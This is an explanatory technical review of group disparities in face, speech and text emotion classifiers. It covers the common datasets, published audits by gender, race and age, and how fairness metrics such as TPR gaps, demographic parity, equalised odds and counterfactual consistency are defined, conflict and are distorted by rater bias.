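# Reducing group disparities in emotion classifiers: data augmentation, model correction and their limits

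## What emotion classifiers predict and where group disparities come from

An emotion classifier is a model that assigns an emotion, or a score for each of several emotions, to a face, a voice recording or a piece of text. Developers build these models for call-centre analytics, tutoring software, mental-health assessment, automated interviews and crowd security. Their error rates differ between demographic groups. For example, a model may detect anger more often in men's voices than in women's, or label a smiling face as sad more often when the person is not white. A group disparity is a difference between demographic groups in how often the model is right or how often it outputs a given emotion. Researchers try to reduce these disparities by changing the training data, the model or the way its outputs are used.

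Emotion classifiers predict what onlookers think a person is feeling. Nobody can reliably tell a person's feelings from a photograph, so the training labels record onlookers' judgments. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the task "apparent emotion recognition" for this reason. A classifier's reported accuracy therefore normally measures its agreement with onlookers.

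### From raters' votes to a score

The labels come from onlookers, called raters, who each pick an emotion from a fixed list. Most lists start from the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed as universal (happiness, surprise, anger, fear, disgust and sadness) and add neutral. Suppose ten raters hear the same clip and six choose anger, three disgust and one neutral. The majority label is anger, which discards the other four votes. A distributional label keeps all ten as shares of 0.6 for anger, 0.3 for disgust and 0.1 for neutral.

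A neural network then learns to map items to labels. Its encoder turns the face or clip into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a raw score $z_k$ for each emotion $k$. The softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

During training, the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, compares these probabilities with the label $y$. With a majority label, the sum has only one nonzero term. With a distributional label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the share of raters who chose each emotion. Standard training, which fairness studies use as the baseline, adjusts the network to minimise the average of this loss over all training items, without taking groups into account.

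To classify emotions from faces, developers usually train a convolutional network or a transformer on the cropped image. For voices, most train a small classifier on top of an encoder such as HuBERT or WavLM, which has already been trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. Text classifiers work the same way, with a language model as the encoder. Multimodal language models can classify emotions without emotion-specific training by choosing from a list of permitted emotions in the prompt.

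Researchers need to score classifiers with a measure that reflects performance on rare emotions. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) pooled four face datasets in which 41.8% of the images are labelled happy and 2.2% disgust. A model that never outputs disgust could still be right 97.8% of the time on these data. Macro-F1 penalizes this failure because it averages the F1 scores of all emotions with equal weight. An emotion's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's detections of that emotion that match the label, and recall, the share of items with that label that the model detects. With seven emotions, a model that never detects one of them cannot score above 6/7, or about 86%.

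A reference label is an emotion label from some source other than onlookers' impressions. One candidate comes from a coding system, also devised by Ekman, that breaks an expression into action units, each a visible facial muscle movement. Action unit 12 raises the lip corners and action unit 6 raises the cheeks, and together they indicate a happy face. A trained coder can record both without judging what the person feels. Another candidate is the speaker's own report.

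### The usual datasets

Five datasets recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Material | Size | Raters per item | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | Internet photographs, 7 emotions | 29,672 images, 15,339 in the single-emotion set | About 40 | Mostly white, by software estimate |
| AffectNet | Internet photographs, 8 emotions | About 1 million images, 291,651 in the hand-labelled set | One for most images | Mostly white, by software estimate |
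| MSP-Podcast | English podcast speech, 8 emotions | Over 100,000 clips in recent releases | At least five | Podcast speakers |
| CREMA-D | Acted English sentences, 6 emotions | 7,442 clips | About ten | 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women |
| IEMOCAP | Acted English two-person scenes, 9 emotions | About 12 hours | Usually three | Ten actors, five men and five women |

The face sets come from internet searches, so nobody asked the people pictured their age, gender or race. Hosseini and colleagues estimated all three with DeepFace, a face-analysis program. Across RAF-DB, AffectNet and two similar sets, Fer2013 and ExpW, the program classed 59.1% of the faces as white, 62.1% as men and about 98% as aged between 16 and 53. These labels include the program's errors, which may differ by group, so they are an awkward basis for measuring disparities. But labelling 400,000 faces by hand would be a lot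 of work.

The photographs are also less natural than their usual description, "in the wild", implies. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, judged 46.5% of their AffectNet sample and 35.3% of their RAF-DB sample to be posed. The acted speech sets openly use actors, which gives researchers clean group labels and an even spread of emotions but rather poor evidence about how people sound when they are actually upset.

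### Three causes of disparity

One cause of group disparities is that some groups appear in few images. Khan and Stinson drew 761 images from AffectNet and RAF-DB and found the darkest skin tones in only 4% of them. Mistakes on 4% of the images barely raise the average loss that the baseline minimises, so the network can leave them uncorrected. Adding images of dark-skinned people would help, as would giving more weight to the few already present.

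A dataset can have many examples of a group and still link a group trait to an emotion. In the pooled face data of Hosseini and colleagues, 8.1% of all images are labelled as anger, and men account for 6.6 of those 8.1 points. Adjusted for the overall share of men, 10.6% of men's faces carry the label, compared with 3.7% of women's. A network can lower its training loss by treating male features as weak evidence of anger, and it will then tend to miss anger in women and label neutral men as angry. Adding more photographs of women with the same mix of emotions would not change this pattern. A repair has to break the link between gender and anger, for instance by adding photographs of angry women or by training the network to ignore cues to gender.

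Finally, raters may judge groups differently. Herbert and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Condry and Condry in which observers of the same infant's reaction tended to call it anger when they believed the infant was a boy and fear when they believed it was a girl. A model trained on such labels learns the same bias. Adding data labeled by the same kind of rater does not help, and testing does not reveal the bias when the test labels share it, because a model that reproduced the raters' judgments perfectly would get a perfect score. This problem calls for correcting the labels.

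The three can coexist in one dataset, and the same gap in the outputs can come from any of them.

### Audits of face classifiers

The early audits tested commercial products. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, and both services assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. According to the incident record in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures about AI, Face++ scored Black players as angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much they smiled. In 2021 Kim and colleagues tested four commercial systems on three age groups, and all four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults. Audits like these can show that a gap exists but reveal little about its cause, because auditors can't examine the vendors' training data.

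Khan and Stinson tested two open models, one trained on RAF-DB and one on AffectNet. They ran both on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces with labels for observed race, and sampled 2,650 of the results. They then used action units to check how many of the faces given a negative emotion were smiling. The share was 23.4% for faces labelled white, 33% for Black, 35.2% for Indian, 35.6% for East Asian and 37.7% for Southeast Asian faces. The differences for Latino and Middle Eastern faces were not statistically significant. Using action units is a strength because the check does not rely on anyone's impression of the emotion. However, the share of smiles among negative outputs also depends on how often each group smiles in FairFace, so some of the difference could come from the photographs.

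*Faces of Fairness* is the broadest of the face audits. Hosseini and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (MobileNet, ResNet and XceptionNet) and a vision transformer (ViT) on 404,755 images from the four datasets. They fine-tuned only the last layer of CLIP, a vision-language model, and prompted GPT-4o-mini without training it. On 22,858 held-out images, they computed four measures of disparity by age, gender and race, kept the value for the worst emotion on each, and averaged these values into a bias score from 0 to 100.

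| Model | Mean accuracy per emotion (%) | Bias score | Bias score without the error-ratio measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 54.7 | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1 | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet | 57.3 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | 47.5 | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| ViT | 59.2 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | 11.9 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini and ViT combine high accuracy with the most bias, but that ranking depends on one of the four measures. This measure compares groups on the ratio of missed detections to false ones, and it varies far more than the others, reaching 61.7 for ViT on race, where no other measure exceeds 28.9. The last column of the table averages only the other three measures. On that average, the models are within about two points of each other, and CLIP, the least accurate, is the most biased.

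The size of the race gaps does hold up, though with some caution needed. In every model, the share of labelled faces that the model detected differed between racial groups by 19 to 29 percentage points on the emotion with the largest gap. Taking the largest gap across seven emotions tends to pick out the noisiest estimate, and some of the groups are very small. Surprised faces that DeepFace classed as Indian make up less than 0.05% of the pooled data, which would be about a dozen images in the held-out set. Age showed the smallest gaps, but the data include so few children and older people that this probably reflects a comparison between young and middle-aged adults.

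### Audits of speech classifiers

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) did a comparable study for speech in *Emo-bias*. They trained 96 classifiers, using 15 pretrained speech encoders and one set of classical audio features on each of six datasets. They used distributional labels and counted an emotion as detected when its probability exceeded $1/n$ for $n$ emotions, so one clip could have several emotions. They measured disparity as F1 for women minus F1 for men for each emotion.

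Averaged over emotions, most models did slightly better on women, but the gaps for individual emotions were larger and depended mainly on the dataset. On BIIC-Podcast, a set of Mandarin podcasts, F1 was about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech and about 29 points higher for women on happy speech. On MSP-Podcast, which covers the same eight emotions in English, both of these gaps were small, and the largest gap was for anger, in women's favour. Across models, the average absolute gap was 7.6 to 11.3 points on BIIC-Podcast and 2.7 to 4.2 on IEMOCAP. The classical features produced the smallest gaps overall, which Lin and colleagues attribute to their low accuracy, since a model that detects little for anyone has little room for a gap.

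*Emo-bias* goes further than most audits in looking for the cause of these gaps. For each dataset, it correlated the difference between women's and men's average labels for each emotion with the F1 gap for that emotion. The correlation was positive for all 96 classifiers, strong on acted sets (0.62 to 0.96 on CREMA-D) and weaker on podcasts (0.22 to 0.48 on MSP-Podcast). Each correlation is based on only four to eleven emotions, so the individual figures are not very reliable, but the fact that all 96 are positive is hard to dismiss. A measure of gender bias in the pretrained encoders had no consistent relation to the gaps. Together, these results suggest that the gaps come from the link between gender and emotion in the training data. However, some of the correlation may be arithmetic, because F1 rises with how common an emotion is in the group under test, even when the model detects it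 equally well in both groups.

Race has been studied less in speech. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) fine-tuned HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D and found bias by sex in several emotions, while race and ethnicity contributed weakly. CREMA-D has roughly equal numbers of clips per emotion, so a shortage of particular emotions probably does not explain the sex gaps. The paper suggests the surplus of male speakers as one influence.

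### Language models as emotion classifiers

Audits of prompted language models have multiplied since late 2025. Herbert and colleagues' audit has the cleanest design. They took 1,000 text captions of photographs, swapped only the gender words, and asked six models to choose from 26 emotions. For GPT-5-mini, no emotion differed significantly between the two versions. Across all six models, four of 155 tests were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. But the test compares totals, so it would miss changes that cancel out, such as sadness added to one woman's caption and dropped from another's.

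Results for speech are less reassuring. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested five speech language models on television dialogue in English, Japanese and German. For each emotion, they compared the true-positive rate, the share of items labelled with that emotion that the model detects, between women and men. Averaged over emotions, the gap was between 9.2 and 9.8 points for four of the models. The fifth, Ultravox, had a gap of 2.8 points but also the lowest accuracy, 25.3%. When the prompt also included a transcript, Ultravox's accuracy rose to 30.8% and its gap to 7.8 points. The gaps for the other four narrowed, though GPT-4o-mini's audio version became less even by other measures. A small gap in one language did not predict a small gap in another.

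Licht (2025), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, examined how models rate the intensity of emotion in video, a different task from naming the emotion. On clips of actors, four of five Gemini and Qwen models underrated men more than women, with a difference of 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In recordings of Canadian parliamentary debates, four of the five also scored women higher than men, relative to human ratings. But human raters had scored the actresses about 0.055 higher than the actors under matched conditions. Licht's data cannot show whether the women acted more intensely or the raters perceived more intensity in them. If the raters did, the models' error adds to theirs.

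Ordinary recordings make it hard to isolate the effect of voice either, because speakers also differ in their words, styles and microphones. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by synthesising 120 neutral sentences, each in ten expressive styles and 24 voices that vary by gender, age band and accent. Any gap that remains must come from the voice. However, one speech synthesiser produces every voice, and its version of an older woman's voice may not match a real one.

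### Where a repair can act

Hosseini and colleagues sort repairs by whether they act before, during or after training. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of speech research by Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), uses four stages because it separates changes to the encoder's features from changes to training. In the three-stage division, the stage of a repair affects who can make it.

Whoever controls the dataset can add or synthesise items, rebalance groups or correct labels. Changing the training, by weighting some groups more heavily, penalising gaps between groups or removing group information from the encoder, requires access to the network and usually a group label for every training item. Changing the outputs, for example by setting a different detection threshold for each emotion, requires neither the training data nor the network's weights. Apart from rewording the prompt, this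 is the only option for a customer using a closed model such as GPT-4o-mini. But some output corrections use a separate threshold for each group, which requires the customer to know the group of the other person on the call.

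## Fairness metrics for emotion classes

A call centre that knows its callers' genders can check an anger detector for gender disparities by counting the clips it flags in each group. Suppose the centre has 1,000 clips of women, 100 of which raters labelled angry, and 1,000 clips of men, 200 of which they labelled angry. For women, the detector flags 60 of the 100 clips labelled angry and 45 of the other 900. For men, it flags 160 of the 200 clips labelled angry and 80 of the other 800. Biased raters would distort any figure that relies on the labels, but this example assumes for now that the labels are correct.

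| Measure for anger | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clips labelled angry | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Output rate (share flagged) | 0.105 | 0.24 | 0.135 |
| True-positive rate | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.035 |

The detector is worse for women on some metrics and better on others. It misses 40% of angry clips from women and 20% of those from men, but it falsely flags men as angry twice as often as women. Its overall accuracy is higher for women because their clips contain less anger to miss and it falsely flags them less often.

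### Rates and gaps

Let $Y$ be an item's label, $\hat{Y}$ the classifier's output and $G$ the person's group. For emotion $k$ and group $g$, the output rate, true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are:

$$r_{k,g} = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid G=g)$$

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{k,g} = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=k,\, G=g)$$

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{k,g} = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y\neq k,\, G=g)$$

The demographic parity gap, or DP gap, is the difference between groups in output rate. With more than two groups, the usual choice is the largest difference between any two of them:

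$$\mathrm{DP}_k = \max_{g,h}\, \lvert r_{k,g} - r_{k,h} \rvert$$

The TPR gap and the FPR gap have the same form, with $\mathrm{TPR}_{k,g}$ or $\mathrm{FPR}_{k,g}$ in place of $r_{k,g}$. Some researchers use the standard deviation across groups instead, which gives smaller numbers. If three groups have a TPR of 0.8 and a fourth has 0.6, the largest difference is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.087.

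*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds, which requires the output to be independent of the group given the true label. For a yes-or-no decision such as the anger flag, this means equal TPRs and equal FPRs across groups. The paper also proposes a looser requirement, equal opportunity, which covers only the TPR for the outcome that people want, such as a loan for those who would repay it. Emotions have no such outcome, so researchers usually compute the TPR gap for every emotion.

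There are two non-equivalent ways to extend equalised odds to several emotions. *EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark of methods for reducing gender gaps in speech classifiers, treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and compares TPRs and FPRs across groups. The speech survey by Lin and colleagues instead requires $P(\hat{Y}=j \mid Y=k, G=g)$ to match across groups for every pair of emotions $j$ and $k$. A classifier could pass the yes-or-no version even if its false anger alerts came from neutral clips for men and from disgusted clips for women. It could also pass the full comparison and have unequal FPRs. If it often mistakes disgust for anger, and women's non-angry clips contain more disgust than men's, its FPR for anger will be higher for women.

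The F1 gap is the difference between groups in F1, which can be written in terms of the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

$$F1_{k,g} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}_{k,g}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}_{k,g} + \mathrm{FP}_{k,g} + \mathrm{FN}_{k,g}}$$

F1 depends on the label rate, a problem that also arose in the *Emo-bias* audit. Suppose the call centre's detector improved until it had the same TPR and FPR for women as for men, 0.80 and 0.10. It would then flag 80 of the 100 angry women and 90 who were not angry, for an F1 of 0.59, against 0.73 for men. The F1 gap would barely change, even though the detector satisfied equalised odds exactly.

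Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the group that the classifier serves worst:

$$\min_{g}\, P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=g)$$

In the example, the minimum is 0.88, the figure for men. Some researchers define the groups as combinations of gender and label, which lowers the minimum to 0.60, the figure for angry women.

All these numbers depend on a decision threshold. *EMO-Debias* uses the same threshold as the *Emo-bias* audit, about 0.17 for six emotions. A different threshold would give different gaps and could reverse which group is worse off. However, Hardt et al. note that if the underlying score is independent of the group given the label, every threshold satisfies equalised odds.

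### Why demographic parity and equalised odds conflict

A group's output rate combines its TPR and its FPR, weighted by how common the emotion is. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of group $g$'s items labelled with the emotion in question. Then:

$$r_g = \pi_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-\pi_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

For women in the example, the output rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105. A perfect detector has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its output rate equals the label rate. It would flag 10% of women's clips and 20% of men's, so it would still have a DP gap of 0.10.

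Now suppose a detector satisfies equalised odds, with the same TPR $t$ and the same FPR $f$ for groups $g$ and $h$. Subtracting one output rate from the other gives:

$$r_g - r_h = (\pi_g - \pi_h)(t - f)$$

The DP gap is zero only if the label rates are equal or $t = f$. A detector with $t = f$ is useless because it flags angry clips no more often than other clips. No useful detector can therefore satisfy both criteria when label rates differ. The gap also grows as the detector improves, from 0.07 when both groups have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 to 0.10 when the detector is perfect.

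Forcing parity can cause errors even for a detector that ranks every angry clip above every other clip. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clips from women and 200 of every 1,000 from men are angry, and the call centre requires 150 flags per 1,000 clips for each gender. The detector then flags 50 clips from women who are not angry and misses 50 clips from angry men.

Hardt and his co-authors raise this objection to demographic parity because a perfect predictor ought to count as fair. They also object that parity permits careful decisions for one group and careless ones for another. Suppose the men's clips also included only 100 angry ones, and the detector flagged 30 of them plus 75 others. The output rates would match at 0.105, but the detector would find only 30% of the men's angry clips, half the share it finds for women. When label rates are equal, equalised odds guarantees demographic parity,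 but the converse does not hold.

The argument for demographic parity depends on doubting the label rates. If men and women express anger equally often but the labels show different rates, a detector with a perfect score on equalised odds reproduces the labelling error. If the difference in label rates is real, demographic parity penalises the detector for reflecting it, as Lin et al. point out for cultures that differ in expressiveness. The detector's output rates alone cannot show which case applies.

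The speech audits found small gaps in inaccurate models. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every clip the same label satisfies both criteria exactly. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (Lin, Chou and Lee, 2025) included a model that guesses at random in its tests on CREMA-D. That model's TPR gap between men and women was 0.060 and its DP gap was 0.015, compared with 0.278 and 0.103 for the baseline, which was trained on data with a deliberate gender skew. But its macro-F1 was 0.360, compared with 0.651 for the baseline.

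### Counterfactual consistency

A counterfactual is a copy of an item in which the person's group attribute changes and the expression stays the same. Counterfactual consistency is the share of outputs that stay the same when the classifier receives the copy $x_i'$ instead of the original $x_i$:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{Y}(x_i) = \hat{Y}(x_i')\right]$$

Consistency ($C$) needs no emotion labels, and it counts the offsetting changes that Herbert and colleagues' comparison of totals would miss. Suppose software converts women's voices to men's in 1,000 clips, and the classifier's output changes for 70 of them, 60 from neutral to angry and 10 from angry to neutral. Consistency is 93%, while the number of angry outputs rises by only 50. Since $C$ doesn't show which way outputs changed, it makes sense to report the output rates before and after conversion as well.

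The copy is hard to make. Strict counterfactual fairness, which Cheong and colleagues applied to facial expressions, requires a causal model of how gender or race shapes the signal. For text, swapping gender words comes fairly close to this standard. For speech, Lin and his co-authors write in their survey that no such causal model exists, and that voice conversion alters more than the speaker's group and leaves detectable artefacts. A classifier's output may therefore change because of the artefacts. One way to check is to convert women's voices to other women's voices with the same software and see how many outputs change anyway.

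High consistency also does not guarantee equal error rates. A classifier may ignore gender and still make more errors on women, for example because the women in the test set speak more quietly or have worse recordings.

### Combining emotions into one number

A classifier with $K$ emotions has $K$ TPR gaps, and most papers reduce them to one figure. Let $d_k$ be the gap for emotion $k$. The usual summaries are the mean, the root mean square (RMS) and the maximum:

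$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k d_k \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k d_k^2} \qquad \max_k\, d_k$$

Consider two classifiers with six emotions. Classifier A has a gap of 0.05 on every emotion, and classifier B has a gap of 0.30 on anger and none on the rest.

| Summary | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RMS | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The mean makes the two look equally fair, although B would be a serious problem for anyone using it to detect anger. The RMS separates them but is still less than half of B's anger gap, and only the maximum shows that gap in full.

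Taking the maximum favours noisy estimates, as in the race gaps of Hosseini and colleagues, and the problem grows with the number of groups. Suppose every group has a true TPR of 0.70 and 100 clips labelled angry. By chance alone, the expected gap is about 5 points between two groups, and the expected largest gap among six groups is about 12. A race gap over six groups will tend to look worse than a gender gap over two, even if the classifier has the same true TPR for every group.

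Averages of signed differences are worse than any of these because opposite gaps cancel. If a classifier is 20 points better for women on sadness and 20 points better for men on anger, the two differences average to zero. Signed DP gaps always average to zero when a classifier outputs exactly one emotion per item, because its output rates sum to one in each group.

Papers on similar tasks summarize gaps differently, and a single paper may use more than one summary. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which tests a sentiment classifier on text from two racial groups, reports the mean for the DP gap and the RMS for the TPR gap. *CO-VADA* (2025), a study of voice augmentation, computes its TPR gap over every pair of groups in every emotion class. The gaps reported in these two papers are therefore not comparable.

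### One name for several quantities

The names are no more reliable than the numbers. Several face studies report the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest and call this "equal opportunity". The definition by Hardt and colleagues concerns true-positive rates, which are a different quantity, and it yields a difference that should be 0, where the face studies have a ratio that should be 1. If the accuracy in the ratio averages over emotions, it also lets opposite gaps cancel. Here is what some common definitions give for the call centre's anger detector:

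| Name in the paper | Quantity | Value for the anger example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Difference in TPR | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | Lowest group accuracy divided by highest | 0.96 |
| Equalised odds | TPR gap and FPR gap, reported separately | 0.20 and 0.05 |
| Equalised odds | TPR gap plus FPR gap | 0.25 |
| Demographic parity | Difference in output rates | 0.135 |
| Demographic parity | Largest deviation from the overall output rate | 0.068 |

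*Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023), a paper on classifiers with few group labels, uses the sum of the two gaps as its definition. In their CREMA-D experiments, Lin and colleagues base the DP gap on the deviation from the overall rate, which is half the ordinary difference when there are two groups of equal size. They then take the square root of the summed squares over emotions without dividing by the number of emotions, so the same gaps give a larger figure on a dataset with more emotions.

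The face audit by Hosseini and colleagues reports "equal opportunity" and "equalised odds" scores that are hard to reconcile. For MobileNet on surprised faces, the gap between racial groups is 20.5 points on "equal opportunity" but 5.9 on "equalised odds". Equalised odds requires equal TPRs as well as equal FPRs, so a score that adds the TPR and FPR gaps or takes the larger could not be below 20.5, and even their average could not be below 10.25. The 5.9 must therefore measure something else. The choice of metric also changes how the models rank. Averaged over age, gender and race, GPT-4o-mini has the lowest score of the six models on "equalised odds" (8.0), which would make it the fairest, and the highest on "equal opportunity" (18.8), which would make it the least fair.

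### Sample size and significance

A TPR is calculated only from the items with the emotion in question, which may be few. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the TPR and $n$ the number of such items in the group. For the call centre, this gives 0.049 for women and 0.028 for men, so the 95% confidence interval for the TPR gap of 0.20 runs from about 0.09 to 0.31. With a fifth as many clips, it would run from about −0.05 to 0.45, and the same observed gap would be compatible with no true gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true TPR gap of 5 points when the TPRs are near 0.70, a test set needs roughly 1,300 clips of that emotion from each group. CREMA-D averages about 1,240 clips per emotion for men and women combined.

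Even these figures are optimistic for speech, because clips from the same speaker are not independent. If a detector fails on one woman's voice, it will probably fail on most of her clips. A test that resamples whole speakers would account for this.

The random guesser in the CREMA-D experiments gives a rough idea of how noisy the TPR gap is in practice. It cannot treat men and women differently, so its gap of 0.060 is due to chance. A repair that cut the gap from 0.08 to 0.06 on that test set would have been very weak evidence of an improvement.

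In *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models*, Lian and Celiktutan (2025) criticise earlier face studies for running no significance tests and propose a permutation test. For each emotion, they find the group with the highest TPR and compute how far each other group falls below it. They then shuffle the group labels between each such pair of groups 10,000 times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. They keep the gap if this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles and otherwise set it to zero. On the call centre's 300 angry clips, a gap of 0.20 or more in men's favour would occur in about two of 10,000 shuffles.

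They ran the test on a Swin Transformer, an image network, trained on AffectNet, using group labels that human annotators had assigned to the test images. The largest significant TPR gaps were:

| Attribute | Largest gap (points) | Emotion | Best-served group | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9.3 | Anger | Men | Women |
| Race | 16.6 | Fear | Indian | East Asian |
| Age | 34.2 | Disgust | 4–39 | 70 and over |

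The age result contrasts with the audit by Hosseini and colleagues, where no model's largest TPR gap by age exceeded 10 points. Lian and Celiktutan used separate bands for ages 0–3 and 70 and over, while Hosseini and colleagues used four wider bands and estimated ages with software. Broad groups and wrong group labels can both hide a real gap.

The test is a little too lenient because it picks the group that is ahead in the data and then tests whether that group's lead is significant. With two groups, a nominal 5% threshold lets through about 10% of chance gaps, and with four or five groups it lets through more. The main text also describes no correction for multiple tests, although each model involves 56 comparisons across seven emotions and three attributes. But 39 of the 56 were significant, far more than chance could explain, so the overall pattern is solid even if a few of the individual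 gaps are not.

Setting insignificant gaps to zero is a more serious problem, because the smallest groups then tend to look the fairest. RAF-DB has fewer than 20 images of fear on an African-American face, before any split into training and test sets. If a fifth of them went into the test set, each image would change the group's TPR by at least 25 percentage points, and almost no gap could reach significance. Lian and Celiktutan warn that their zeros do not mean the observed gap was zero, which a confidence interval would make clear.

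Their main proposal deals with test sets that have no group labels. The usual workaround is to let a second classifier guess each person's group, as DeepFace does, errors included. Lian and Celiktutan instead take a separate set of faces with known groups, such as FairFace, and run it through the emotion classifier. They also run the test images of one emotion, say anger, through the same network. For each image they keep the encoder's list of numbers, called an embedding. For emotion $e$ and group $s$, with embedding sets $\mathcal{Z}_e$ and $\mathcal{Z}_s$, they compute the average similarity:

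$$A(e,s) = \frac{1}{2\,\lvert\mathcal{Z}_s\rvert\,\lvert\mathcal{Z}_e\rvert} \sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}_e}\sum_{z'\in\mathcal{Z}_s} \left(\cos(z,z') + 1\right)$$

If angry test faces are closer to men's faces than to women's, the method predicts that the emotion classifier will detect anger better in men. For all 21 combinations of emotion and attribute, it identified the same best-served group as the gaps computed from human group labels. Group labels guessed by another classifier gave the wrong group in five of the 21 combinations when that classifier was trained on FairFace, and in eight when it was trained on a smaller set, UTKFace. All of these mistakes concerned race or age, while guessed gender labels worked fairly well.

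The reported size of the gaps is harder to accept. The differences in similarity matched the human-labelled TPR gaps to within one percentage point on average for every emotion and attribute, but similarity and detection rate are different quantities with no obvious reason to share a scale. Similarity also depends on the expressions in the reference faces. If women in FairFace smile more than men, happy test faces will be closer to women's faces whether or not the classifier detects happiness better in women. The method looks useful for choosing which group to examine first, but less useful for measuring the size of its disadvantage.

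### Choosing a metric for a use

The right metric depends on which error causes the harm. A crisis line that uses a classifier to prioritise distressed callers should look at the TPR gap for sadness and fear, because the harm comes from missing one. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) likewise recommends equal opportunity when false negatives are the greater worry. The crisis line should also look at the lowest TPR of any group, because a classifier that misses half the distressed callers in every group has no TPR gap.

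A security system that sends guards towards people it classifies as angry does harm through false alerts, so the FPR gap for anger is the main one to monitor. In the call-centre example, a man who is not angry is twice as likely to be flagged as a woman who is not angry. But a flag on a woman is more likely to be false, since 43% of the flags on women are false, against 33% of those on men. If guards treat every alert the same way, the FPR gap matters more, because it reflects the difference in people's risk of being wrongly flagged. If guards first decide whether an alert is credible, they need to know the precision for each group, which indicates how far to trust an alert.

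The DP gap suits settings where the output determines how people are treated and there is good reason to expect equal rates, such as job applicants who all read the same script. It is also the natural measure when there are no trustworthy labels, together with counterfactual consistency if the counterfactual copies are good enough. For comparing general-purpose classifiers, macro-F1 for each group is a reasonable start if the groups have similar label rates. If they don't, it is safer to report the TPR and FPR for each emotion, with the number of items used to calculate each rate.

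## Measuring fairness when labels are human judgments

The call-centre figures were calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. If raters judge women and men differently, the same calculations can show a false gap or hide a real one. The following example shows how, using clips that all have a reference label as well.

### How rater bias distorts the metrics

Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips of women and 1,000 of men, and the reference label is "angry" for 100 clips in each group. Among the clips of women, raters mark 60 of these 100 as angry and no others. Among the clips of men, they mark 80 of the 100 as angry, plus 40 others.

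An auditor with only the raters' labels computes the TPR over the clips that raters marked angry. For group $g$, let $p_g$ be the share of those clips that are angry by the reference label. The model flags that share at its true TPR and the rest at its true FPR, so:

$$\mathrm{TPR}^{\text{measured}}_g = p_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-p_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

The formula assumes that the model's output is independent of the raters' label, given the group and the reference label. For men, this means that the model detects the angry men whom raters missed as often as those they noticed, and that it flags the 40 men wrongly marked as angry no more often than other men who are not angry.

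For women, $p$ is 60/60 = 1, and for men it is 80/120 = 2/3. Suppose a model has a true TPR of 0.80 and a true FPR of 0.05 for both groups. Its measured TPR is 0.80 for women and 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.55 for men. The model satisfies equalised odds, but its measured TPR is 25 points lower for men.

The auditor's TPR leaves out the 40 angry women whom raters missed. When the model correctly detects their anger, the auditor counts a false positive, which raises the measured FPR.

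A model that copies the raters exactly gets a perfect score against their labels in both groups. Measured against the reference label, it misses 40% of angry women and 20% of angry men, and all its false alerts are for men.

| Model | Group | Measured TPR | True TPR | Measured FPR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true rates | Women | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.082 | 0.05 |
| Equal true rates | Men | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
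| Copies the raters | Women | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the raters | Men | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.044 |

When the true rates are the same in both groups, the measured TPR gap is $(p_g - p_h)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$. The gap therefore grows as the model improves, reaching 33 points for a perfect detector.

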